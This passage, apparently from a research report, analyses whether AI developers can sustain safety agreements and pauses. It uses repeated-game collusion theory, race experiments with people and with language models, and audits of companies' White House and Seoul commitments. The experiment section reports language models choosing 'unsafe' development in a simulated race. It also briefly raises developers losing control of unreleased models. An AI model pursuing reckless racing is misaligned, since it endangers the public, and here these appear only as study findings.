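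Vipra and Korinek also see dangers in concentration itself. Monopoly profits could buy more chips and talent and so speed up development. Gan's model does not capture this, because it assumes that each developer's computing power does not depend on the number of developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree that richer firms move faster, but find that in a small group the extra money also improves safety. A single AI model used across the economy could spread one flaw to many industries at once. Customers with no alternative supplier cannot leave over poor quality, which weakens the pressure for safety in Tsoy's model.

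Vipra and Korinek propose keeping the market open to new firms while holding the leading developers to high safety standards, as governments do with public utilities. This would address the harm a monopolist causes to others, but it relies on regulators that can resist pressure from the companies they oversee. Vipra and Korinek expect concentration to make such pressure harder to resist, because a few very profitable companies would have more to gain from lobbying for weak rules.

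## Repeated-game models: when rivals keep an agreement

In Gan's race model, developers choose their pace only once, so nobody can respond if one of them breaks an agreement. Real developers release new models every few months and can react to what their rivals did last time. A developer that breaks an agreement now may be worse off later when its rivals respond, and that prospect can be enough to make it keep the agreement without a court or regulator.

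Economists developed the theory of agreements between rivals to explain price-fixing. Firms can't sue one another for breaking an illegal agreement to keep prices high, so the agreement lasts only while each firm does better by keeping it. Voluntary safety agreements have the same weakness.

### The price-fixing condition

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets out the standard model. In it, n firms sell the same product at the same unit cost. They all charge a high price and share a total profit of π in each period. If one firm cuts its price slightly, it wins every customer and earns almost all of π. From the next period on, the others cut their prices to cost and no firm makes a profit.

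The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. It can also include the chance that there will be a next period. For example, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game with an 80% chance of another round, so δ was 0.8.

A firm that keeps the agreement earns π/n now, a next-period profit worth δπ/n today, then δ²π/n, and so on. These add up to π/(n(1 − δ)). A firm that cheats earns π once. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

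π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, so δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold rises with n because a member of a larger group has a smaller share to protect and more customers to steal.

If the others need T periods to respond, the cheater earns π in each of them, which is worth π(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ) in total. The condition becomes

δ^T ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Firms | Lowest δ, response after one period | Lowest δ, response after four periods | Longest response time if firms want a 20% annual return |
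|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 3.8 years |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 2.2 years |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1 year |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 7 months |

The response times in the last column look generous, since rivals notice a new model on the day it comes out. The times are shorter for start-ups that need their money to double every year, because they discount the future much more heavily. For an agreement to hold, three such firms would have to respond within seven months, and six within about three months.

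Firms are also rarely equal. A firm that receives a share s of the profit needs δ ≥ 1 − s to keep the agreement, so the firm with the smallest share is the most tempted to cheat. If profits were proportional to computing power, SpaceXAI would get about 10% of the five leading developers' total, and its threshold would be about 0.90, compared with 0.80 for each of five equal firms.

Real cartels are often larger than one might expect from these numbers. Davies and Olczak, economists at the University of East Anglia, report that prosecuted cartels have six members on average, often of very different sizes. They contrast this with the evidence on tacit collusion, in which firms coordinate without an explicit agreement. Talking probably helps larger groups settle terms and resolve disputes. However, large cartels may also be easier to catch, in which case prosecuted cartels would be larger than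 cartels in general.

### How a safety agreement differs

A price war can reduce profits to nothing, but AI developers that race still earn money. Let C be a developer's profit per period when everyone keeps a safety agreement, D its profit in a period when it cheats, and R its profit once everyone is racing. It keeps the agreement if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δR/(1 − δ), so δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − R).

With C = 10, D = 14 and R = 8, the threshold is 0.67. If R is 9.5, the threshold rises to 0.89, because returning to racing is only slightly worse than cooperating. If R equals C, no firm is patient enough to keep the agreement.

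Price-fixing is the special case in which C = π/n, D = π and R = 0. In general, the number of firms affects the agreement only by changing C, D and R. An extra member gives a cheater one more rival to take customers from, which raises D. But in most of the one-off race models, racing is more dangerous with more developers, which lowers R and gives everyone a stronger reason to keep the agreement. Which effect is larger depends on the industry, so the price-fixing thresholds don't apply directly to AI.

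A firm that undercuts a cartel loses its advantage as soon as the others cut their prices, but a developer that trains in secret during a pause keeps what it has learned, and its rivals may need months to catch up even at full speed. Unlike undercutting a cartel, though, racing increases the risk of a disaster that would ruin the cheater's own business, so some developers might keep a safety agreement even when there is little threat of retaliation.

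Ivaldi and colleagues stress that retaliation deters cheating only if firms would still want to carry it out after a breach. In a safety agreement, the obvious threat is to resume development, which also endangers the company that retaliates. Anthropic's old exception for less careful competitors amounted to such a threat. If everyone believed resuming would be disastrous, a rival might doubt the company would do it.

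### Temptation when profits are high

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied a cartel in a market where demand fluctuates and all the firms can see how strong it is before they set their prices. A boom raises the gain from cheating, which depends on current profits, without changing the loss, which depends on average future profits.

Suppose that current profits are k times the average. A cheater gains the other firms' share, kπ(n − 1)/n, and loses future profits worth δπ/(n(1 − δ)). It keeps the agreement if

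δ ≥ k(n − 1)/(1 + k(n − 1)).

For three firms, the threshold is 0.67 in a normal period, 0.80 when profits are double the average and 0.89 when they are four times the average.

The cartel can survive a boom by lowering its price just enough to make undercutting unprofitable. If its members can choose only between the full cartel price and open competition, a boom sets off a price war. A safety agreement with adjustable limits might likewise survive a period in which an all-or-nothing pause would fail. But AI profits are likely to jump when a much more capable model comes out, and that could also be when relaxing the limits is most dangerous.

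High profits threaten an agreement only if they are temporary. Ivaldi and colleagues show that steady growth makes cooperation easier as long as no new firms enter, because future profits are larger than present ones. For three firms in a market that grows 20% every period, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.56. If Anthropic's managers expect its rapid growth to continue, they have a large stake in future cooperation. If they think the boom is about to end, cheating is most tempting, because current profits are high and they have less to lose later.

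### Breakdowns without cheating

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members can't be sure whether anyone has cheated. Ivaldi and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified version in which each of two firms sees only its own price and sales, and demand disappears by chance in some periods. A firm that sells nothing doesn't know whether demand disappeared or its rival undercut it.

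If the firms always assumed bad luck, each could cheat and blame the market. So they have to start a price war whenever sales collapse, even though both have kept the agreement. The war has to last long enough to deter cheating, but a longer one wastes profits. With δ = 0.9, a two-period war is enough if demand disappears 10% of the time, and a four-period war is needed if it disappears 30% of the time. If demand disappears more than 44% of the time, even a permanent price war would not deter cheating.

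A pause in AI training could fail in the same way. A developer that releases a surprisingly good model during the pause may have trained it in secret, improved the post-training of an older model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, or finished it before the pause. Rivals that can't tell which happened may start training again. The damage would last longer than in a cartel, because prices can return to their old level after a price war, but developers keep the capabilities they gain while racing. Inspections that can show a developer kept to the pause would therefore be almost as valuable as inspections that catch violations.

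Green and Porter's theory predicts that agreements break down after unexpectedly weak demand, while Rotemberg and Saloner's predicts breakdowns when demand is strong. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984), an earlier version of their later paper, examined a railway cartel that operated between Chicago and New York in the 1880s. The worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, when the railways carried 5.1 to 7.7 million bushels of wheat a year from Chicago, compared with at most 4.1 million a year in the other four years from 1880 to 1886.

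Low prices during a price war could have attracted that traffic, so the weather is a better test. Ships on the Great Lakes competed with the railways, and the lake route was closed for longer in the three price-war years than in most of the others. But it was closed for just as long in 1883, when there was no price war, as in 1884.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing, found little sign of price wars in booms or recessions. But prices in high-margin industries moved against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere, as Rotemberg and Saloner predicted. The reasoning about temptation is sound, but it does not reliably predict when a particular agreement will fail.

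### Newcomers and the value of the future

Expected entry weakens an agreement before any newcomer arrives. Suppose a newcomer appears with probability q in each future period and competes away all the profit in that period. A firm that cheats today still gains as much as before, but it has less future profit to lose. Extending Ivaldi and colleagues' two-firm formula to n firms gives

δ ≥ (n − 1)/(n − q).

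For three firms, an even chance of entry raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.80.

The effect is larger if an outsider might replace the existing firms altogether. If this happens with probability ρ in each period, the condition is

δ(1 − ρ) ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With three firms and a 25% chance of replacement, δ must be at least 0.89 for an agreement to last. If the chance is a third or more, no agreement can last. The same is true if the innovator is one of the three firms and drives the other two out of business. A developer that expects some company, perhaps itself, to win the AI race outright within a few years has little future cooperation to lose.

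Followers that match the leaders' models within months are a milder threat, because so far the leaders have kept releasing better models and their revenue has kept growing. During a pause, however, the leaders would have no new models to sell, so outsiders that kept training would be much more like the newcomers in these formulas.

### Pacing against a shared disaster

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh released in September 2026, builds the danger of AI into the game itself:

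- Two firms choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time.
- A safety threshold marks how capable AI can be without any risk of disaster. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing.
- Once the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time.
- A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when they advance together.

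Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold, which involves no risk. In a simple version of the model, the risk is a constant λ per year whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. A year of racing takes a firm 1 − g further than a year of pacing. If both firms pace, each loses (1 − g)α from its own slower progress but gains (1 − g)β from its rival's. Pacing together is therefore at least as profitable as racing together if

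λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

A firm that slows down alone gets nothing in return from its rival. If it is slightly ahead, it can still keep the frontier safe for a while by slowing down, but this pays only if

λ > (1 − g)α.

Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. The two cut-offs are then 5% and 10% a year.

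| Risk of disaster per year while racing | Possible equilibrium for firms that start level at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Only pacing |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. If the risk is 9% and the firms discount future profits at 30% a year, pacing is worth 16% more to each of them than racing. But a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

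The lowest range is the most worrying for anyone relying on voluntary restraint. At a risk of 4% a year, both firms race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years is about 33%. They accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. The model would allow more cooperation if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced three-quarters as fast as a racing firm, the cut-offs would fall to 2.5% and 5%. More patient firms are at least as willing to pace, because they give more weight to the higher risks that come later in a race.

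If one firm starts behind, the model's pacing strategy lets that firm race until it catches up. A leader at the threshold may have to advance slowly in the meantime and give up its lead. Real developers would find that hard to accept, especially if their investors had paid for the lead.

Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race. Both pace until one speeds up, and then both race permanently. This threat is credible in the middle range because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

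### Hidden capabilities and response time

The model so far assumes that each firm can see how capable the other's technology is. In another version, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, after a lag of L. A firm can therefore race in secret for the whole lag before its rival finds out. By then it is L(1 − g) further ahead than it would have been, and the rival can't close the gap because both firms now race at the same speed.

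The longest lag that pacing can survive increases with the risk. In the example, with the same discount rate of 30%, it is five months if the risk is 5.5% a year, about ten months at 6% and two years at 7%. Above 10%, pacing survives any lag because the danger alone deters racing. But when capabilities are hidden, joint racing is also a possible outcome at every level of risk.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in the companies, such as METR's, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. These evaluators may be needed more than the analysis implies, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden capability brings neither profit nor danger until deployment. But a developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and could lose control of it.

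Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how much monitoring a pause would need if the rivals were two countries. In Gan's example, the leader is six months ahead, and if it stopped while the follower continued in secret, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. A 32% chance of discovering the breach in that time is enough to deter it, because discovery leads to an open race that is worse for both countries. But a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success.

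The follower's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later it breaks the agreement, the less time it needs to catch up. It would need 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. Monitoring has to become more intensive as that time shrinks, and after about 19 months it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the pause last about 32 months, while doubling it would make the pause unworkable from the start.

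Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. He also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive, even though the leader in his scenario would still reach the final capability level first after restarting. More generally, a pause in training that lets everyone keep buying chips becomes easier to break every month, so limits on new chips would probably help it last.

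### What a durable agreement needs

The models agree most clearly that a developer must learn of a rival's breach while it can still respond effectively. For AI, that means seeing inside the rival company before a release. If detection is fast enough, a larger group need not be an obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh note that their earlier result on stopping extends to any number of firms if each sees immediately when another stops. The last firm still developing would choose to stop once the risk was high enough, so the firm that stops before it can do so safely, and so on back to the first.

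The terms also have to be clear enough for everyone to recognise a breach. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that cartel members may disagree about whether a Christmas promotion or a better product counts as cheating. Developers would face harder questions, such as whether a pause on training covers post-training or experiments with small models. Measuring training compute would help with large runs, but it would miss many improvements that need little compute.

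Even a well-designed agreement may never start. In many of these models, racing is an equilibrium whenever pacing is, and the theory doesn't predict which one firms will choose. A government could help, even without penalties, by bringing the firms together and setting a common starting date, because each would then have more reason to expect the others to join. This would not help if the firms thought the risk was too low to justify slowing down.

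Both main models in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* have two firms, and the paper does not cover larger groups. With three or more, two developers might pace while a third races, or each might leave retaliation to another. The safety threshold also rises at a fixed speed whatever the firms do, although in practice AI developers employ many of the people doing safety research.

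In all these models, firms maximise profit, or countries pursue their national interest in a similar way. Real developers have founders with strong beliefs, employees who can resign and investors with different time horizons. Some might keep a promise at a loss, while others might race for power or prestige even when it was bad for business. Either would change the thresholds, and outsiders can't easily tell which kind of rival a developer thinks it is facing.

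## Experiments with people and language models

In the models of races and repeated games, firms work out what is best for them and expect their rivals to do the same. Experiments can test whether people in a similar position behave that way. Researchers pay participants according to how well they do in a simplified game, and change one condition at a time.

### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired participants online and asked each to run a company in a technology race:

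- In every round, both players choose at the same time between safe development, which moves their company one step forward, and unsafe development, which moves it one and a half steps.
- If both choose safe, each earns 1 unit that round. If both choose unsafe, each earns 2. If they differ, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.
- From the fifth round on, every round has a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasts nine rounds on average.
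- The player who has taken more steps wins 100 units, worth £2. Tied players split the prize.
- The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe. A player who loses the race faces no such risk.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people.

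Two players who always choose safe can each expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 units. If p is the maximum risk, two players who always choose unsafe can each expect (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2) units, and a player who always chooses unsafe against a safe opponent can expect (1 − p)(100 + 9 × 2.4). *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the predicted shares of unsafe choices in the table below, which come from a version of the game in which more successful strategies spread through a population.

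| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe choices, predicted | Unsafe choices, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 2% | 56% |

At 60%, the prediction is 98% because a player can choose unsafe once and then copy the opponent's previous choice. Against someone who always chooses safe, that player stays half a step ahead and wins with very little risk, whereas a player who switches to always unsafe loses money. Always choosing safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three levels. At 90%, winning after many unsafe choices is so dangerous that a player does better to start safe and stay half a step behind an unsafe opponent. In equilibrium, both players then start safe and copy each other, which keeps both safe throughout.

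People responded to the risk much less than predicted. They were more careful than predicted at 10% and 60%, and far less careful at 90%, where two players who always chose safe could expect £1.18 each and two who always chose unsafe could expect 14p each. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference. They added the 10% group later. That group chose unsafe more often, but this is weak evidence that risk matters, because 69% of the group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in unsafe choices was not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

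The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. The odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. A player's attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, predicted almost nothing.

Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, but this result is less certain than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, an estimate that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). After a player's own unsafe choice, being further ahead was estimated to increase the odds of another, perhaps because players who like the unsafe option get ahead by using it. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis before collecting the data.

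Participants responded to their opponent's last move, which fits the repeated-game models, where each firm's restraint depends on its rival's. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the number of competitors, because every participant had only one opponent. It also leaves out the shared danger in Gan's model, since a setback hurt only the winner.

### Language models in the same race

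Pham and colleagues put seven language models in the same two-player race, each against copies of itself. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose the unsafe option when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. At both levels, it was closer to the equilibrium than people were.

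They also ran races with three, four and five companies, using the two OpenAI models.

| Companies | GPT-5-nano, unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the group grew. GPT-5.4-nano's rate is much higher here than in the two-player race, but Pham and colleagues did not run a matched two-player version, so the comparison is unreliable. Each figure in the table comes from 30 races.

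Adding companies also changed the payoffs. If k of N companies choose safe, each safe company earns 4/D − 1 in that round and each unsafe one earns 6/D, where D = k + 1.5(N − k). When everyone chooses safe, each company earns 1 unit in a group of two but loses 0.2 units in a group of five. A model that chose unsafe more often in a larger group might therefore be reacting to the lower payoff for choosing safe, not to the number of rivals.

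The models' choices are weak evidence about firms because a sentence in the prompt can reverse them. Pham and colleagues varied the description of the company's executive, and changing it from very cautious to very fond of risk raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the seven models they tested this way. A researcher could therefore get almost any result by choosing the description. The models' training data also includes a lot of text about AI races and safety, and their developers train them to behave safely, so the words "safe" and "unsafe" may affect their choices more than the payoffs do.

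Copies of one model also behave much more alike than rival companies do. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

Some models may not understand the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models would probably do much better, but Pham and colleagues did not report results on this test for the seven models in the two-player comparison.

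### The number of firms in price and output experiments

Economists have much more experimental evidence on whether small groups cooperate, because they have studied collusion in the laboratory for decades. In *Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004), groups of two to five participants acted as firms that each chose how much to produce. Without talking, pairs sometimes held back output to keep the price up, but groups of four or five generally did not.

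Later work supports this. In *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) combined earlier results with two experiments of their own and found that collusion fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four. *Tacit Collusion*, another meta-analysis, found little sign that journals had favoured studies with the expected result.

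Adding a firm to a market changes both the incentives to collude and the number of people who have to coordinate. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021) separated these effects in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*. With the usual payoffs, pairs colluded more than groups of four. When Hanaki and Masiliūnas adjusted the payoffs so that colluding was worth the same in groups of two, three and four, and so was cheating, group size no longer affected average output.

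Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, also held the main incentives constant, including the minimum discount factor needed for cooperation, but got a different result. Participants cooperated 57% of the time in pairs and 13% of the time in groups of nine. Over 21 games, groups of two and three learned to cooperate more, while larger groups did not. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to uncertainty about the other players. If each player has an 80% chance of cooperating, the chance that all of a player's partners cooperate is 80% in a pair but only 17% (0.8^8) in a group of nine.

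Their design is closer to AI developers' situation, because nobody knew when a game would end. Hanaki and Masiliūnas used a fixed 20 rounds, and in theory firms that know which round is last have no reason to cooperate in any round. The number of firms therefore probably has an effect of its own, though part of the effect in the older experiments came from the payoffs.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann also tested a version in which players could cooperate partially by moving a slider. This greatly reduced cooperation. The result is a reason to doubt that a safety agreement with adjustable limits would last longer than an all-or-nothing pause, since partial cooperation lets players reduce their cooperation a little at a time.

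### How talking changes the result

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, tested whether communication helps larger groups collude. In their experiments, 168 participants acted as firms, each choosing a price between 0 and 100, and the cheapest firm won every customer. In the main experiment, groups played 29 rounds in silence, then 24 rounds with a minute of typed chat before each one. Any agreements they made were not binding.

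| Firms | Average price without talking | Average price with talking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 |

Eight firms that could talk kept prices slightly higher than two that could not. In repeated-game theory, n firms can sustain a high price only if the discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n, but this threshold did not predict the firms' behaviour well. After the twentieth round of each phase, the game had a five-in-six chance of continuing, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.83. Four firms need only 0.75, but they almost never sustained a high price without talking. Eight firms need 0.875, so their agreements should have collapsed, yet many lasted.

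Larger groups repaired broken agreements less often. When the price dropped below 99, pairs returned to the full price of 100 in the next round 19% of the time, compared with 9% for groups of four and 1% for groups of eight.

The benefits of talking also continued after it stopped. Fonseca and Normann let some groups of four talk in the first phase but not in the second. These groups' average price in the second phase was 67, compared with 6 for groups that had never talked. Regular meetings between AI developers might have a similar effect, although the groups in the experiment had already had 29 rounds of practice at cooperating.

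*Why factors facilitating collusion may not predict cartel occurrence* reports a later experiment in which firms chose output instead of price. The number of firms made no significant difference once they could talk. Both experiments may help explain why prosecuted cartels are often large. Pairs can often keep prices up without talking, so larger groups have more to gain from an explicit agreement.

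The kind of communication matters too. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* compared free conversation with non-binding announcements of future prices. Announcements helped firms collude only when there were two identical firms. A unilateral commitment, such as a published safety framework, resembles an announcement more than a conversation, and there are more than two frontier developers, with differences between them.

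Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020) found that unverifiable statements about future plans raised prices substantially, while verifiable information about past conduct raised them only slightly. AI developers may still need inspections, because secret training could go unnoticed. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, by contrast, the computer showed everyone's price after each round, so cheating was exposed at once.

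### Students and companies

Fonseca and Normann decided which groups could talk, so their experiment can show cause and effect in a way that records of real cartels cannot. Those records include only firms that chose to form a cartel and were caught. The result is strong evidence that talking helps people cooperate when each has a reason to cheat. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be among real firms, because participants earned £13.71 on average for about an hour and did not answer to investors.

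Larger stakes could make companies more cautious or less. A firm with billions in revenue has more to lose from a disaster, and its board has time to consider the risks. But executives also risk other people's money, and investors who expect rapid growth may punish restraint long before an accident happens. Experiments with students could not reproduce that pressure just by paying them more.

Hanaki and Masiliūnas describe an experiment by Waichman and colleagues that included managers as well as students. Without communication, pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but among the managers the difference was not significant. This is too little evidence to say that managers behave differently, but it is a reason not to treat "four are many" as a general rule for businesses.

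Reputation is harder to reproduce. Participants in the race and in the chat experiment were anonymous, so a player who broke an understanding faced consequences only within that game. A frontier developer that breaks a public promise may lose staff, customers or the trust of a government, so its promises should last longer than those made in the laboratory. But companies can also, for example, rewrite a promise or dispute that they broke it, which the students could not do.

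The collusion experiments also differ from a safety agreement because firms that keep prices high gain at their customers' expense, while keeping a safety agreement protects people outside the group. Some executives and employees might accept lower profits to protect others, but none of these experiments gave participants that choice.

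## Audits of whether companies did what they promised

Researchers have checked whether AI companies kept the public safety promises they have made since 2023. The leading developers have published evidence of doing about three-quarters of what they promised the White House. But ten months after the deadline, two-fifths of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published the safety framework they promised. Nearly all this evidence comes from the companies' own publications, which limits what it can prove.

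### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues examined all 16 companies that had accepted the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. A company got a point if its publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside research did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363. The whole team settled the rest.

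In the seventh commitment, companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children. Wang and colleagues turned this into four indicators. The White House had not explained what "empowering" a team meant, so they required each company to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Anthropic got no point because it had described faster safety work as a company goal but had not said what power its team had. The test for protecting children was more lenient. Meta passed because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

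The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%). Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven got no points and the average was 17%. One table in the paper gives Palantir full marks on this commitment instead of none, which would raise the average to 23%.

A company could keep its promise and still score zero. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found too little evidence, and only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that guarded its weights well might have a good reason not to describe its defences in detail, since doing so could help a thief. Still, at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points for protecting weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

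High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, but those without models that generate either got full marks automatically. All 16 companies got the point for describing what their models can do, which any company selling a product would do anyway.

A score of zero comes closest to showing a breach under the sixth commitment, because companies had promised to publish. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published safety evaluations of their flagship models. Microsoft and Inflection could still say that their models were not powerful enough to be covered, because they signed the narrower July 2023 text.

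Questioning companies directly gave similar results. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their commitments, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and labelling, but less progress on sharing information and reporting to the public.

### Do the leaders keep their word better?

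The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The table groups Wang and colleagues' detailed scores by membership and includes the disputed points for Palantir.

| Commitment | Indicators | Forum members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 67% | 17% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 83% | 35% |
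| Protecting model weights | 3 | 44% | 10% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 75% | 10% |
| Labelling AI-generated content | 4 | 100% | 88% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 81% | 54% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 75% | 43% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 50% | 27% |

Part of the lead comes from the scoring, because Forum membership alone was enough to earn two of the points for sharing information. Without those two indicators, the averages would be 73% and 42%, so most of the gap would remain.

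The scores do not seem to simply reflect larger firms publishing more. Apple, the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024, came last, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Anthropic, a much smaller company, came second. Nvidia and IBM, both very large, scored 50% and 53%.

Members scored far higher than the other companies on the commitment to reward people for reporting flaws, which is the best evidence that members also did more. Outsiders must know about a reward scheme before they can take part, so a company has little reason to keep one secret. A score of zero therefore probably means that the company had no scheme covering its AI systems.

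That still doesn't show that they keep their promises better. A company that sells a popular chatbot has its own reasons to look for flaws in it, whether or not it promised to. The commitments also fitted some signatories badly. Several of the other companies mainly use or adapt models that someone else built, so they have few model weights of their own to protect and less testing to report.

The data also cannot separate Forum membership from early enthusiasm, because all six members were among the first seven signatories. The other early signatory, Inflection, scored only 37%, but Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff by then.

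The audit compares frontier developers with other companies in the same industry at the same time, so it provides little evidence about whether a small group is more trustworthy than a large one. To test the effect of group size, researchers would need to compare periods or industries with different numbers of leading companies under similar pressure.

### The promise to publish a safety framework

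The Seoul commitments are easier to audit because companies promised to produce a specific document by a set date. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, to explain how it would keep its models below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. According to the law firm Freshfields, the thresholds were due before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

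Magic, Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.AI later joined the sixteen original signatories, bringing the number to twenty. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. An earlier version of METR's list included Nvidia among the companies without a framework, so at least one company published its framework after METR started the list. The number of published frameworks was still twelve in December 2025.

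Six of the remaining eight had published nothing that METR listed: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing rules for managing AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A lenient count would include those two, bringing the number that honoured the commitment to fourteen. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) excluded them in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* and concluded that eight of the twenty had failed to honour the commitment.

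The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that two of the eight missing companies, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. The Index did not cover the other six. If none of the twelve companies with a published framework had withdrawn it, between 12 and 18 had one in June.

A published framework may also leave out part of what the company promised. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025, but only eight of those frameworks set conditions for halting development of a model.

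From 2026 onwards, a new safety framework is weaker evidence that a company kept its promise, because the law may require one. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice, which calls for a safety framework, so it may have an unpublished one.

### The Chinese signatories

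Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul. The organisers had approached others, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cautions that their absence did not necessarily mean they were uninterested. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, MLex (2025) reported that the UK government had added more Chinese companies to the list, including MiniMax. They had little time to meet the original deadline, but ten months later they still had not published frameworks.

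None of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by the end of 2025, compared with twelve of the other seventeen. If the eight companies without a framework were a random selection of the twenty signatories, the chance that all three Chinese companies would be among them is only about 5%. The difference may therefore be more than chance, though three companies are too few for a firm conclusion. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes compliance with the commitments as "patchy" worldwide.

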